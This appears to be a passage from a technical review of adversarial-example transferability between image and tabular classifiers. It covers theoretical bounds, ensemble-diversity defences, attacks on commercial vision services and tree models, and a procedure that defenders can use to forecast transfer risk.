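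- B is the greatest length of either model's input gradient.
- R_max is the highest cosine between the two gradients over all inputs and labels.

The bound holds only if the denominator is positive.

Each term in the denominator corresponds to a step in the attack. To succeed on a model, the attack must make the chosen label's loss no higher than the true label's. It can raise the true label's loss by at most εB, which accounts for the 1 in the brackets. It can also lower the chosen label's loss, but if the two models' gradients are at an angle θ, the perturbation is at least θ/2 away from one of them. On that model, the loss falls by at most εB cos(θ/2), and this cosine is the square root in the denominator. Curvature can add ½βε² to each of the two changes.

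An attack can therefore transfer only if at least one of the models already had a true-label loss as large as the denominator. By Markov's inequality, a loss that averages ξ reaches t on at most a fraction ξ/t of inputs, which gives the bound.

Suppose that the average losses sum to 0.1, ℓ_min is 4, εB is 1 and βε² is 0.2.

| Gradients | Denominator | Upper bound on transfer |
|---|---|---|
| Identical | 4 − 2 − 0.2 = 1.8 | 0.056 |
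| Perpendicular | 4 − 1.71 − 0.2 = 2.09 | 0.048 |
| Opposite | 4 − 1 − 0.2 = 2.8 | 0.036 |
| Identical, but half as long | 4 − 1 − 0.2 = 2.8 | 0.036 |

Making the two models' gradients perpendicular does little to lower the bound, because a perturbation midway between them is 45 degrees from each and keeps 71% of its full effect on each model. Halving the gradients' length lowers the bound as much as turning them in opposite directions.

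The lower bound is more complicated:

transfer probability ≥ (1 − α) − (η_F + η_G) − (ε(1 + α) + c_F(1 − α)) / (c_G + ε) − ε(1 − α) / (c_G + ε) × √(2 − 2R_min)

Here α is the attack's failure rate on the surrogate F, and η_F and η_G are the models' error rates on unaltered inputs. R_min is the lowest cosine between the models' gradients at any input. The last square root is the distance between unit vectors along the two gradients, so it is 0 when the gradients point the same way and 1.41 when they are perpendicular.

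For each model and input, let d be the model's lowest loss for any label after the attack minus its loss for the chosen label before the attack, and let g be the length of the model's gradient. Then c_F is the largest value of (d + ½βε²)/g over all inputs for F, and c_G is the smallest value of (d − ½βε²)/g over all inputs for G. The term ½βε² allows for curvature.

This bound can be useless even in the easiest case. If F and G are the same model, it makes no errors on unaltered inputs and the attack always fools it, then the true transfer rate is 100%. The formula, however, reduces to (c_G − c_F)/(c_G + ε). Since c_F is a maximum and c_G a minimum of nearly the same quantity, the bound is at most zero when the denominator is positive.

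Lowering β raises the lower bound and reduces the upper one, so smoothness alone favours neither the defender nor the attacker. It makes the gradients at the original input a better guide to what happens within the perturbation budget, whether or not those gradients are aligned.

The bounds are little help in predicting transfer between real networks. R_max and R_min are extremes of the cosine over all inputs, but training can reduce the cosine only at the images it uses. A single input where the gradients point in the same direction sets R_max to 1, even if average alignment is low. A network with ReLU units is also generally not β-smooth for any finite β, because its gradient jumps where a unit switches on or off. A single ambiguous image can make ℓ_min so small that the upper bound no longer applies. The analysis is more useful as a reason to control gradient size and smoothness along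 with alignment.

### Close boundaries with perpendicular gradients

A simple example shows how alignment can mislead. Let t(x₁) be a zigzag that rises and falls with a slope of 1 and never goes beyond ±0.01. Consider two classifiers with the scores

f(x) = x₂ − t(x₁) and g(x) = x₂ + t(x₁)

Their gradients are (−1, 1) and (1, 1) where the zigzag rises, and they swap where it falls. The two gradients are perpendicular everywhere except at the corners, where they are undefined. Yet both boundaries lie within 0.01 of the line x₂ = 0, so an input at a height of 0.5 crosses both if it moves straight down by slightly more than 0.51.

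A single small step along one classifier's gradient leaves the other's score unchanged, as the first-order formula predicts. But as a many-step attack crosses the zigzag's corners, the gradient switches between the two diagonals, so the sideways movements tend to cancel and the attack moves down towards both boundaries.

Smoothness rules this out because the two gradients of f differ by a vector of length 2, so in a β-smooth model the points where they occur must be at least 2/β apart. With β = 0.5, that distance is 4, far more than the width of one tooth of the zigzag. Dhawan's motion-detecting networks may be a real case of something similar, since they shared many weaknesses despite an average cosine near zero.

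### Penalizing the cosine alone

*TRS* also proposes a training method of the same name. For each pair of members, it adds the following to the training loss:

λₐ |cosine between the gradients| + λ_b × (largest sum of the two gradient lengths near the image)

The penalty uses the absolute value of the cosine because a cosine of −1 would make the members opposed rather than independent. The second term penalizes gradient length at the point in a small neighbourhood where the gradients are longest. Gradient length is a proxy for smoothness because penalizing it tends to limit the network's weights and therefore its curvature.

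The researchers compared the full penalty with two simpler ones. The table shows robust accuracy, the share of attacked images that the ensemble still labels correctly, under white-box l-infinity attacks. These attacks could change each pixel value, on a scale from 0 to 1, by at most 0.1 on handwritten digits and 0.01 on CIFAR-10.

| Penalty | Digits, 1 step | Digits, 50 steps | CIFAR-10, 50 steps |
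|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine only | 66.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Cosine and gradient length at the image | 91.2% | 73.4% | 15.7% |
| Cosine and largest gradient length nearby | 95.6% | 93.0% | 50.5% |

Penalizing only the cosine gave no protection against the 50-step attack. This differs from the one-step result, as one would expect if training had changed the gradients at the images but left the gradients around them irregular. Under the same 50-step attack, GAL, which uses a similar cosine penalty, still classified only 4.1% of the digits correctly, while DVERGE classified 69.2% correctly.

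These three rows do not show how much the cosine term contributes, because they all include it. In a separate comparison of the two terms, the smoothing term mattered slightly more, but the ensemble performed best with both.

### Stronger attacks

The TRS ensemble's result on digits held up against a stronger gradient attack, APGD with cross-entropy, one of the methods in AutoAttack. Of the three robust accuracies, the first stayed at 0.0%, the second fell from 73.4% to 69.8%, and the third fell from 93.0% to 91.7%. Another attack, EAD, cut the full TRS ensemble's robust accuracy to 1.4%. However, EAD balances perturbation size against success instead of keeping to a fixed budget, so it may have used larger perturbations.

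On CIFAR-10, the evidence against diversity defences is much stronger. *DVERGE* had already found that, at a perturbation budget of 0.02, an ADP ensemble of eight models kept 4.9% robust accuracy under white-box attack but only 0.4% under transferred attacks, which suggests gradient masking.

In *MORA*, Yu, Gao and Xu (2022) give two reasons why ordinary attacks make such ensembles look more robust than they are. Averaging the members' probabilities can mask gradients when the members are very confident, and opposing gradients from different members can cancel out. Their attack therefore weights each member by how much a change in its margin would change the ensemble's margin. It also stops attacking members that already misclassify the input.

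The next table gives their results for ensembles of three on CIFAR-10, at a budget of 0.01.

| Defence | Accuracy without attack | Ordinary 50-to-100-step class of attack (PGD) | AutoAttack | MORA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADP | 92.9% | 6.0% | 1.0% | 0.3% |
| GAL | 89.4% | 8.1% | 0.9% | 0.5% |
| DVERGE | 92.0% | 44.5% | 30.6% | 25.3% |
| TRS, retrained | 70.0% | 14.0% | 8.5% | 7.6% |

PGD is the usual many-step gradient attack, with up to 100 steps from each of five random starts. Yu and colleagues had no trained TRS models to download, so they trained their own with the official code, and these were much weaker than the originals. Most of the TRS drop from 50.5% to 7.6% therefore comes from the retraining, and only 6.4 points separate PGD from MORA. They did not attack digit classifiers, so their results do not affect the 91.7% figure.

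They also found that an attacker can fool the ensemble without fooling most of its members. Fooling three of eight was often enough when the ensemble averaged probabilities, and two of eight when it averaged raw scores. For example, if two members score −4 and the other six score 1, the total is −2 and the ensemble is wrong, even if attacks transfer poorly between members.

An ensemble that chooses one member at random for each input creates a different problem for evaluation. Suppose two linear members have perpendicular gradients of length 1 and both start with a score of 0.9 on the correct side. With an l2 budget of 1, a step midway between the gradients lowers each score by only 0.71 and fools neither member. A step along one member's gradient fools that member, so the ensemble errs half the time. Dbouk and Shanbhag (2022), in *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles*, prove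 that an attack on the average loss can miss such perturbations even for linear classifiers, and point out that training for dissimilar gradients can exploit this flaw. Their own attack goes through the members one at a time. Under this attack, randomized pairs of adversarially trained networks did worse than a single network, though they had previously seemed about 15 points more robust.

### Smoother members share more weaknesses

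The advice to smooth an ensemble's members has a drawback. In *LOTOS*, Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny, Sundaram and Chandrasekaran (2024) capped how much each layer of their ResNet-18 networks could stretch any input. This limited each network's Lipschitz constant, the most that the output can change per unit of change in the input. As they lowered the cap, each network became more robust, but attacks transferred more often between networks.

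They support this with a bound. If both models' losses have a Lipschitz constant of at most L, then on attacks computed on F,

difference between the models' average losses ≤ 2Lε + difference on unaltered inputs

A small L forces the two models to behave similarly under attack, but this could be because both resist it. At L = 0, no attack would change either model's loss. The bound is therefore compatible with more transfer but does not imply it, and the researchers present the link between small L and transfer as a conjecture that their experiments support.

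The *LOTOS* finding is compatible with *TRS*, partly because the two papers measure transfer differently. *TRS* uses the share of all inputs on which the attack fools both models, while *LOTOS* uses the share of successful attacks on the surrogate that also fool the target. Suppose smoothing reduces the attack's success on the surrogate from 90% to 40% and raises the share of those successes that transfer from 50% to 80%. Transfer then rises by the *LOTOS* measure but falls from 45% to 32% by the *TRS* measure. The rise may also be partly a selection effect, since the few images that still fool a robust surrogate are probably close to other models' boundaries too.

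The other reason is that TRS penalizes gradient alignment as well as smoothing the models. Smoothing alone limits how much the ensemble members can differ, as with the strongly regularized linear SVMs in the digit experiments.

The remedy in *LOTOS* works on the layers instead of the input gradients. Let A and B be the corresponding layers of two members, and let v_A and v_B be the directions that each stretches most. Training adds the penalty

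max(0, ‖A v_B‖ − m) + max(0, ‖B v_A‖ − m)

where m is a permitted length. Each layer then responds weakly to the direction to which the other responds most. For convolutional layers, one direction per layer is enough in practice, since using 15 reduced transfer by less than one more percentage point. Applying the penalty only to the first layer also works, so the members can have different architectures.

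The table shows robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 under attacks transferred from separately trained networks. The columns for three and nine members come from a separate test of ensemble size.

| Training | Main test, three members | Size test, three members | Size test, nine members |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 30.3% | 16.4% | 17.0% |
| Capped layers | 35.2% | 26.4% | 27.5% |
| Capped layers and LOTOS penalty | 36.3% | 32.2% | 45.1% |

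In the main test, the cap accounts for most of the gain and the penalty adds only 1.1 points. The size test gives better evidence for diversity. A single ordinary network kept 16.1%, so combining nine of them added almost nothing. But nine networks trained with the penalty did much better than three. The main test used networks with batch normalization, which rescales values between layers and makes the cap less accurate. The penalty helps more without batch normalization.

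Combining the two methods also raised robust accuracy, from 30.8% for TRS alone to 35.9% with capped layers and 41.5% with the LOTOS penalty as well. Accuracy on unaltered images fell from 94.4% to 92.7%. Adversarial training without any diversity penalty reached 60.1% robust accuracy, and adding LOTOS raised this only to 61.7%.

All these robust accuracies were measured against attacks transferred from ordinary and capped networks. An attacker who knew the defence could attack the ensemble directly or train a copy of the whole ensemble as a surrogate, a test that *DVERGE* includes. The results give little evidence of how LOTOS would fare against either attack.

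Higher transfer can also be useful. Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny (2025), in *Toward Reliable Machine Unlearning*, describes a method for removing the influence of chosen training examples. The method works better when adversarial examples transfer from the original model to one retrained without those examples.

### Gradient diversity since 2025

Guesmi and Shafique (2025), in *DRIFT*, apply the idea to filters instead of whole classifiers. Their defence puts four small trainable filters in front of a fixed ImageNet classifier and uses them at random. Training keeps the predictions accurate while making the gradients through different filters less aligned. It measures alignment by the squared cosine, which is as high for opposite gradients as for identical ones.

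They state that the probability of an attack computed through one filter succeeding on another is at most the product of a constant, ε, the maximum gradient length and the squared cosine between the two filters' gradients. Their proof sketch does not establish this. The first-order rise in loss is proportional to the cosine, not its square, so at a cosine of 0.1 the attack keeps 10% of its effect instead of 1%. The bound also implies that no attack can succeed at a cosine of zero, but curvature can still let one through.

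The experiments are more persuasive. With a budget of 4/255, an attack that averaged gradients over the random filters left a ResNet with these robust accuracies:

| Training losses | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| Accuracy and adversarial training | 3.7% |
| The same, with gradients separated at the filters' outputs | 39.8% |
| The same, with gradients separated at the classifier's outputs | 47.6% |
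| All of these | 53.8% |

AutoAttack reduced the full defence's accuracy to 50.1%, from 84.7% on unaltered images. The adversarially trained network in the same comparison kept 3.1% under AutoAttack. That network is a weak baseline, because the 30 robust ImageNet models in Bunzel's comparison averaged 46.7% at the same budget.

Dbouk and Shanbhag showed that this kind of averaging attack is unreliable against randomized ensembles, and DRIFT trains its filters to make averaging ineffective. The increase from 3.7% to 53.8% could therefore reflect real robustness, a weaker attack or both. Attacking the filters one at a time, or reweighting them as MORA does, would help separate these explanations.

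Guesmi and Shafique check for gradient masking by comparing the computed slope of the loss with the measured slope in random directions. The typical discrepancy is about 0.005, which they regard as small. But the median gradient length is 1.67, and an ImageNet input usually has about 150,000 values, so the slope in a random direction should be only about 1.67/√150,000, or 0.004. The discrepancy is about as large as the slope being measured, so it is not good evidence that the gradients are accurate.

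*Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (2022) describes a defence that adds random noise inside the network. The defence passes all five standard checks for gradient masking, but its apparent robustness comes from masking. The paper recommends adding attacks that average over the randomness. DRIFT's evaluation includes such attacks, but averaging may not be enough when the filters' gradients are deliberately opposed.

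*Learning from Peers* (2025) attributes part of the weakness of earlier ensemble defences to how they are trained. ADP, GAL and TRS update all members with one shared optimizer, so a change that helps one member can harm another. DVERGE gives each member its own optimizer but does not account for attacks on the whole ensemble. The paper proposes CEAT, which combines separate optimizers with a loss for the whole ensemble. Of the methods compared, CEAT had the lowest attack success both within and between members.

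## Can transfer be predicted before an attack, and for targets without gradients?

A defender can predict fairly well which surrogates will work against a neural network if they first calibrate the predictions with real attacks. An attacker without access to the target has to guess, because gradient size and alignment both depend on the target's gradient. Neither measure is useful for decision trees and random forests, whose gradients are zero or undefined.

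Most of the correlations between gradient alignment and transfer explain results after the fact. Researchers had access to both models, so they could measure the gradients, run the attacks and compare alignment with transfer. Forecasting is harder because it requires a numerical prediction for a surrogate or target whose results were not used to fit the predictor.

### What an attacker can estimate

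An attacker can measure the smoothness and loss variability of their own surrogates. They can estimate alignment by training stand-ins for the target, but these may differ from the real target. Zhang and colleagues measured how well ResNet-18 surrogates aligned with VGG16 networks trained in six ways. A surrogate trained with SAM and JR aligned better with all six than an ordinary surrogate did. One trained with mixup improved on the ordinary surrogate only for the mixup-trained target.

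Even a correct guess about the target's training can lead to a bad choice of surrogate:

| Surrogate training | Alignment with the mixup-trained target | Attack success against it |
|---|---|---|
| Mixup | 0.160 | 54.4% |
| SAM and JR | 0.073 | 94.5% |
| Ordinary | 0.038 | 69.3% |

Of the three surrogates, the one with the best-aligned gradients produced the attacks that transferred worst. Reduced smoothness is a likely reason, since mixup tended to make networks less smooth on these images.

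If the target returns precise scores, an attacker can estimate the first-order effect of an l2 attack with two queries. Let u be the surrogate's gradient divided by its length, and h a small step. Then

(target's loss at x + hu − target's loss at x − hu) / 2h ≈ length of the target's gradient × cosine

This is the product that the first-order formula multiplies by ε. Separating its two factors takes far more queries, because estimating the whole gradient this way takes two per feature, or 1,568 for a digit image. But submitting the finished attack takes only one query and also shows whether the label changes, so the estimate is useful mainly to an attacker who wants to avoid sending anything suspicious.

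### The evidence from commercial services

Without measurements, an attacker has to rely on general advice, such as using a simple surrogate or a particular architecture. In *Transfer Attacks Revisited*, Mao, Fu and colleagues (2022) tested such advice on the vision services of Google, Amazon, Alibaba and Baidu. They combined different surrogates with nine attack algorithms in 180 settings and created 36,000 altered images. The two tasks were recognizing objects and classifying faces by gender.

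The researchers added groups of factors to a regression one after another. These are the results for object recognition with ResNet surrogates:

| Factors included | Variation in error rates explained |
|---|---|
| Target service | 64.5% |
| Plus pretraining and type of training data | 65.6% |
| Plus attack algorithm | 89.9% |
| Plus surrogate depth | 89.9% |
| Plus interactions between surrogate factors | 90.2% |

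The surrogate's properties explained almost nothing, and their small effects were inconsistent. Pretraining lowered the error rate by 1.8 percentage points on objects but raised it by 1.3 to 1.9 points on gender. Adversarial training raised the error rate by 1.0 point on objects and lowered it by 1.6 to 2.1 points on gender. No architecture was best against all the services. Mao and colleagues also found that a surrogate of intermediate depth could outperform both shallower and deeper ones.

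This is strong evidence against choosing a surrogate by its description, but it does not test the three predictors of Demontis and colleagues. The services do not reveal their gradients, and loss variability required too much computation for such large surrogates. Mao and colleagues also defined complexity as the number of layers and parameters, whereas the digit experiments varied regularization within one learning algorithm.

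The large effect of the attack algorithm partly fits the first-order formula. Three of the algorithms search for the smallest perturbation that fools the surrogate, and they did about 12 points worse than the fast gradient sign method, which changes almost every pixel by as much as the budget allows. Transfer was also much more closely related to the perturbation's l2 size than to its l-infinity size.

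Zhang and colleagues reply that alignment and smoothness account for much of the irregularity in transfer. Across eight known targets and three budgets, the two explained 69% to 92% of the variation in success. Treating adversarial training as a yes-or-no variable obscures this pattern, because mild and strong training have opposite effects.

In the tests on commercial services, Mixup surrogates did worse than ordinary ones in all six combinations of service and budget. Surrogates trained with SAM and a penalty on the input gradient did better than ordinary ones in all six. At the larger budget, their attacks on Alibaba's service succeeded 93.4% of the time, compared with 52.2% for an ordinary surrogate.

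The reply is convincing about large differences between surrogates, but less so about small ones. Combining SAM with JR clearly beat JR alone in the laboratory. On the services, the two methods were within two points of each other in five of the six combinations, and the combined method was 6.4 points worse in the sixth. The researchers also could not measure alignment with the services, so their regression applies only to the laboratory targets.

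### A procedure for defenders

A defender has the target and can measure everything that the attacker has to guess. The experiments support a procedure along these lines:

1. Decide which attacker the forecast is about. This means fixing the norm, the budget, the features that the attacker can change and the data they can collect.
2. Train surrogates on data that the target has not seen. They should include several learning algorithms and some smooth, strongly regularized models, because copies of the target can be poor surrogates for it.
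3. Measure each surrogate's alignment with the target, using the ratio that matches the norm, along with its smoothness. Retrain some surrogates on about ten samples of the data to estimate loss variability. Measure the target's gradient size relative to its margin, and check for gradient masking.
4. Run real attacks from some of the surrogates, as well as a white-box attack. Record the target's error rate on unaltered inputs and under random noise of the same size.
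5. Fit a regression of attack success on alignment and smoothness, separately for each budget. Test it on surrogates that were not used to fit it.
6. Report a range for the success of a new surrogate, together with the strongest attack found.

Gradient size can't be used to rank the surrogates in step 5, because it is the same for all of them. It is more useful for comparing versions of the target that use the same learning algorithm.

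The range in step 6 should reflect differences between surrogates as well as between test inputs. If an attack fools the target on 20% of 1,000 images, the sampling error is only about 2.5 percentage points either way. But in the digit experiments, with an l2 budget of 2, the error rate of the low-complexity linear SVM ranged from 8% to 70% depending on the surrogate, and testing more images would not narrow that range.

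Even a good regression leaves considerable uncertainty. If success rates vary between surrogates with a standard deviation of 20 points, a regression that explains 92% of the variation has typical errors of about 6 points, and one that explains 69% has typical errors of about 11. Errors for new surrogates will probably be larger, since these percentages describe the surrogates used in the fit.

The strongest attack tried sets a lower limit on what an attacker could achieve. A white-box attack gives a rough upper limit for transferred attacks, but only if it works properly on the target.

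### Choosing test surrogates by representation similarity

Cox and Bunzel (2025), in *Quantifying the Risk of Transferred Black Box Attacks*, propose choosing surrogates for such a test with centered kernel alignment (CKA), which measures how similarly two networks represent the same inputs.

To compute CKA, the defender feeds a set of inputs to both networks and records the activations, which are the outputs of the units in a layer. For each network, the defender then makes a table of how similar the activations are for every pair of inputs, and centres the table so that its rows and columns average zero. If K and L are the two tables,

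CKA = Σ KᵢⱼLᵢⱼ / √(Σ Kᵢⱼ² × Σ Lᵢⱼ²)

CKA is the cosine between the two tables and ranges from 0 to 1. Suppose a one-unit layer outputs 1, 1, −1 and −1 for four images. Its CKA with a layer that outputs −1, −1, 1 and 1 is 1, because both layers group the images the same way. Its CKA with a layer that outputs 1, −1, 1 and −1 is 0. The layers can have different numbers of units, so CKA can compare different architectures.

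Cox and Bunzel recommend testing with more than two surrogates, preferably five or more. At least one should be similar to the target, with a CKA of about 0.55 or higher, and at least one should be dissimilar, with a CKA of about 0.35 or lower. Most convolutional networks score between 0.32 and 0.57, so these thresholds are near the two ends of the usual range. The defender then estimates the risk by regression.

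They reason that no one can test every possible surrogate, and that a varied set is likely to cover more of the target's weaknesses than several similar models. A wide spread of similarities also makes it easier to estimate how transfer changes with similarity. But the proposal has no experiments of its own and relies on earlier work linking CKA to attack success. The thresholds may also need adjusting for each application.

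CKA can also miss differences that matter to an attacker. The linear models with weights (1, 0) and (1, 10) from the boundary-tilting example score all the data identically, so the CKA of their scores is 1. But the cosine between their gradients is 0.10, and an l2 attack on the second model puts almost all of its perturbation into a feature that the first model ignores. CKA is therefore better for finding a varied set of surrogates than for replacing gradient alignment in predicting transfer.

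### Why gradients fail for decision trees and forests

A decision tree compares one feature of the input with a threshold at each step. A small change to the input has no effect on the output unless it moves a feature across a threshold, where the output can jump. The gradient is therefore zero almost everywhere and undefined at the thresholds. This makes gradient size misleading, because it is zero even when an attack can succeed, and leaves alignment undefined, because its formula divides by the gradient size.

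In the digit experiments of Demontis and colleagues, random forests of 30 trees were the easiest targets to fool with small perturbations but among the hardest with large ones. Attacks with an l2 budget of 1 raised the forests' error rate from 2% to between 42% and 54%, while no other target's error rate exceeded 28%. At a budget of 5, most surrogates caused error rates above 90% on most of the other targets, but the forests' error rates stayed between 51% and 78%.

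The researchers found that the forests are vulnerable to small changes because of the trees' thresholds. The training algorithm picks these thresholds from values in the data, so if a pixel is nearly always black in one class, the threshold may be barely above black. One tree labelled an image as an 8 if a certain pixel was brighter than 0.002 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the attack raised that pixel from 0 to 0.028. Brightening all 784 pixels by 0.002 changes the image by an l2 distance of only 0.056. Since an l2 attack changes almost every pixel, it is likely to cross a threshold in every tree.

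Random noise might have worked nearly as well, but the study does not report testing it. At a budget of 1, the choice of surrogate hardly affected the forests' error rates, whereas the high-complexity linear SVM's error rate ranged from 7% to 28% across the same surrogates. A forest would also have an error rate near 50% if it gave almost every altered image the same label.

On the Android malware, the forests resisted attack. Attacks that added 30 features, using surrogates trained on a fifth of the data, evaded other detectors up to 94% of the time but evaded the forests only 3% to 15% of the time. The forests already missed 5% of unmodified malware. Demontis and colleagues explain that an l1 attack changes few features and is unlikely to affect all the trees. The position of the thresholds also doesn't matter here, because adding a yes-or-no feature crosses any threshold between 0 and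 1. But the two experiments differ in more than the norm, so an l1 attack on the digits would be a cleaner test.

For forests, a better substitute for gradient size would be the number of trees whose votes can change within the attacker's budget. It accounts for both the distance to each threshold and the features each tree uses. Another option is to average the forest's score over random noise, which gives it a usable gradient. With noise of 0.036 per pixel, a threshold at 0.002 produces a steep slope at a black pixel, while a threshold at 0.5 produces almost none. The result depends on the amount of noise, which should match the budget.

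The overlap between the features that an attack changes and those that the trees rely on could substitute for gradient alignment. Itzhakev, Giloni and colleagues (2024) provide some evidence for this in *Addressing Key Challenges of Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in the Tabular Domain*. They computed attacks on neural networks and transferred them to four kinds of tree ensemble. Some attacks changed randomly chosen features, and others changed features that separately trained tree models ranked as important.

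On data about hateful Twitter users, 21% to 87% of the attacks that fooled the surrogate transferred when the features were important, compared with 3% to 14% when they were random. The difference was smaller on hospital data. On video-transmission data, about 74% of attacks transferred to two of the boosted-tree targets whether the features were important or random. Itzhakev and colleagues did not measure the overlap itself, and their attacks could change different numbers of features, so the overlap's value as a predictor is untested.

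### Transfer tests on tabular data

Tabular foundation models are neural networks pretrained on many artificial tables. They classify a new row by reading a set of labelled examples, called the context, without further training. Djilani, Simonetto and colleagues (2025), in *On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models*, tested whether attacks transfer among two of these models (TabPFNv2 and TabICL), five other neural networks, a random forest and XGBoost, which adds up the outputs of many small trees.

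Their measure is the share of positive cases, such as phishing addresses, that a model still recognizes. The table shows the results for the random forest:

| Data | No attack | Direct attack | Strongest transferred attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credit applications | 64.6% | 27.5% | 6.5% |
| Web addresses | 95.9% | 48.3% | 76.3% |
| Intensive-care patients | 49.3% | 11.0% | 11.9% |

On the credit data, the transferred attack did far more damage than the direct one. The direct attack cannot use gradients on a forest, so it has to search for a successful change by trial and error. Its result is therefore not an upper limit on the damage an attacker can do, and a defender should test transferred attacks too.

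Foundation models such as TabICL could also serve as surrogates. On the patient data, attacks computed on TabICL reduced the forest's score to 27.7%, compared with 33.6% for attacks computed on XGBoost. But attacks computed on TabNet, a specialized neural network, reduced it to 11.9%.

Knowing a target foundation model's context could greatly help the attacker. On the credit data, attacks computed on TabPFNv2 reduced the target's score from 59.6% to 9.2% when they used the target's exact context, but only to 32.6% when they used a different context from the same data. A test that gives the surrogate the target's own context may therefore overstate the risk from an attacker who lacks it.

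Djilani and colleagues compare these results with unaltered inputs but not with random noise. Nassiri, Challa and colleagues (2026), in *Attacking Tabular Foundation Models*, include both controls. They attacked TabPFN-2.5, TabICL and XGBoost on two collections of network traffic, using only rows that the target had classified correctly. They queried each target to train a neural network that imitates its output probabilities. They computed attacks on this surrogate and compared them with random noise under the same l-infinity limit.

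The attacks usually changed many more predictions than noise did. Against XGBoost on the N-BaIoT data, with a budget of 0.5 standard deviations per feature, they changed 64.7% of the predictions, while noise changed 26.1%. But against TabICL on the CIC-IDS2017 data, the attack's advantage over noise fell from 35.1 percentage points at a budget of 0.05 to 0.6 points at 0.5. The noise control is necessary because the high success rate at the larger budget mostly reflected TabICL's sensitivity to any change of that size.

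The control is somewhat lenient because it draws each feature's noise uniformly from the permitted range. The typical change is therefore about 58% of the limit, while an optimized attack may push many features all the way to the limit. A stricter control would move every feature by the full limit in a random direction.

The surrogates agreed with their targets on about 98% to 99% of unaltered rows, but this agreement did not predict transfer. With TabICL as the target and a budget of 0.05, the attack's advantage over noise was 35.1 points on CIC-IDS2017 and 0.1 points on N-BaIoT.
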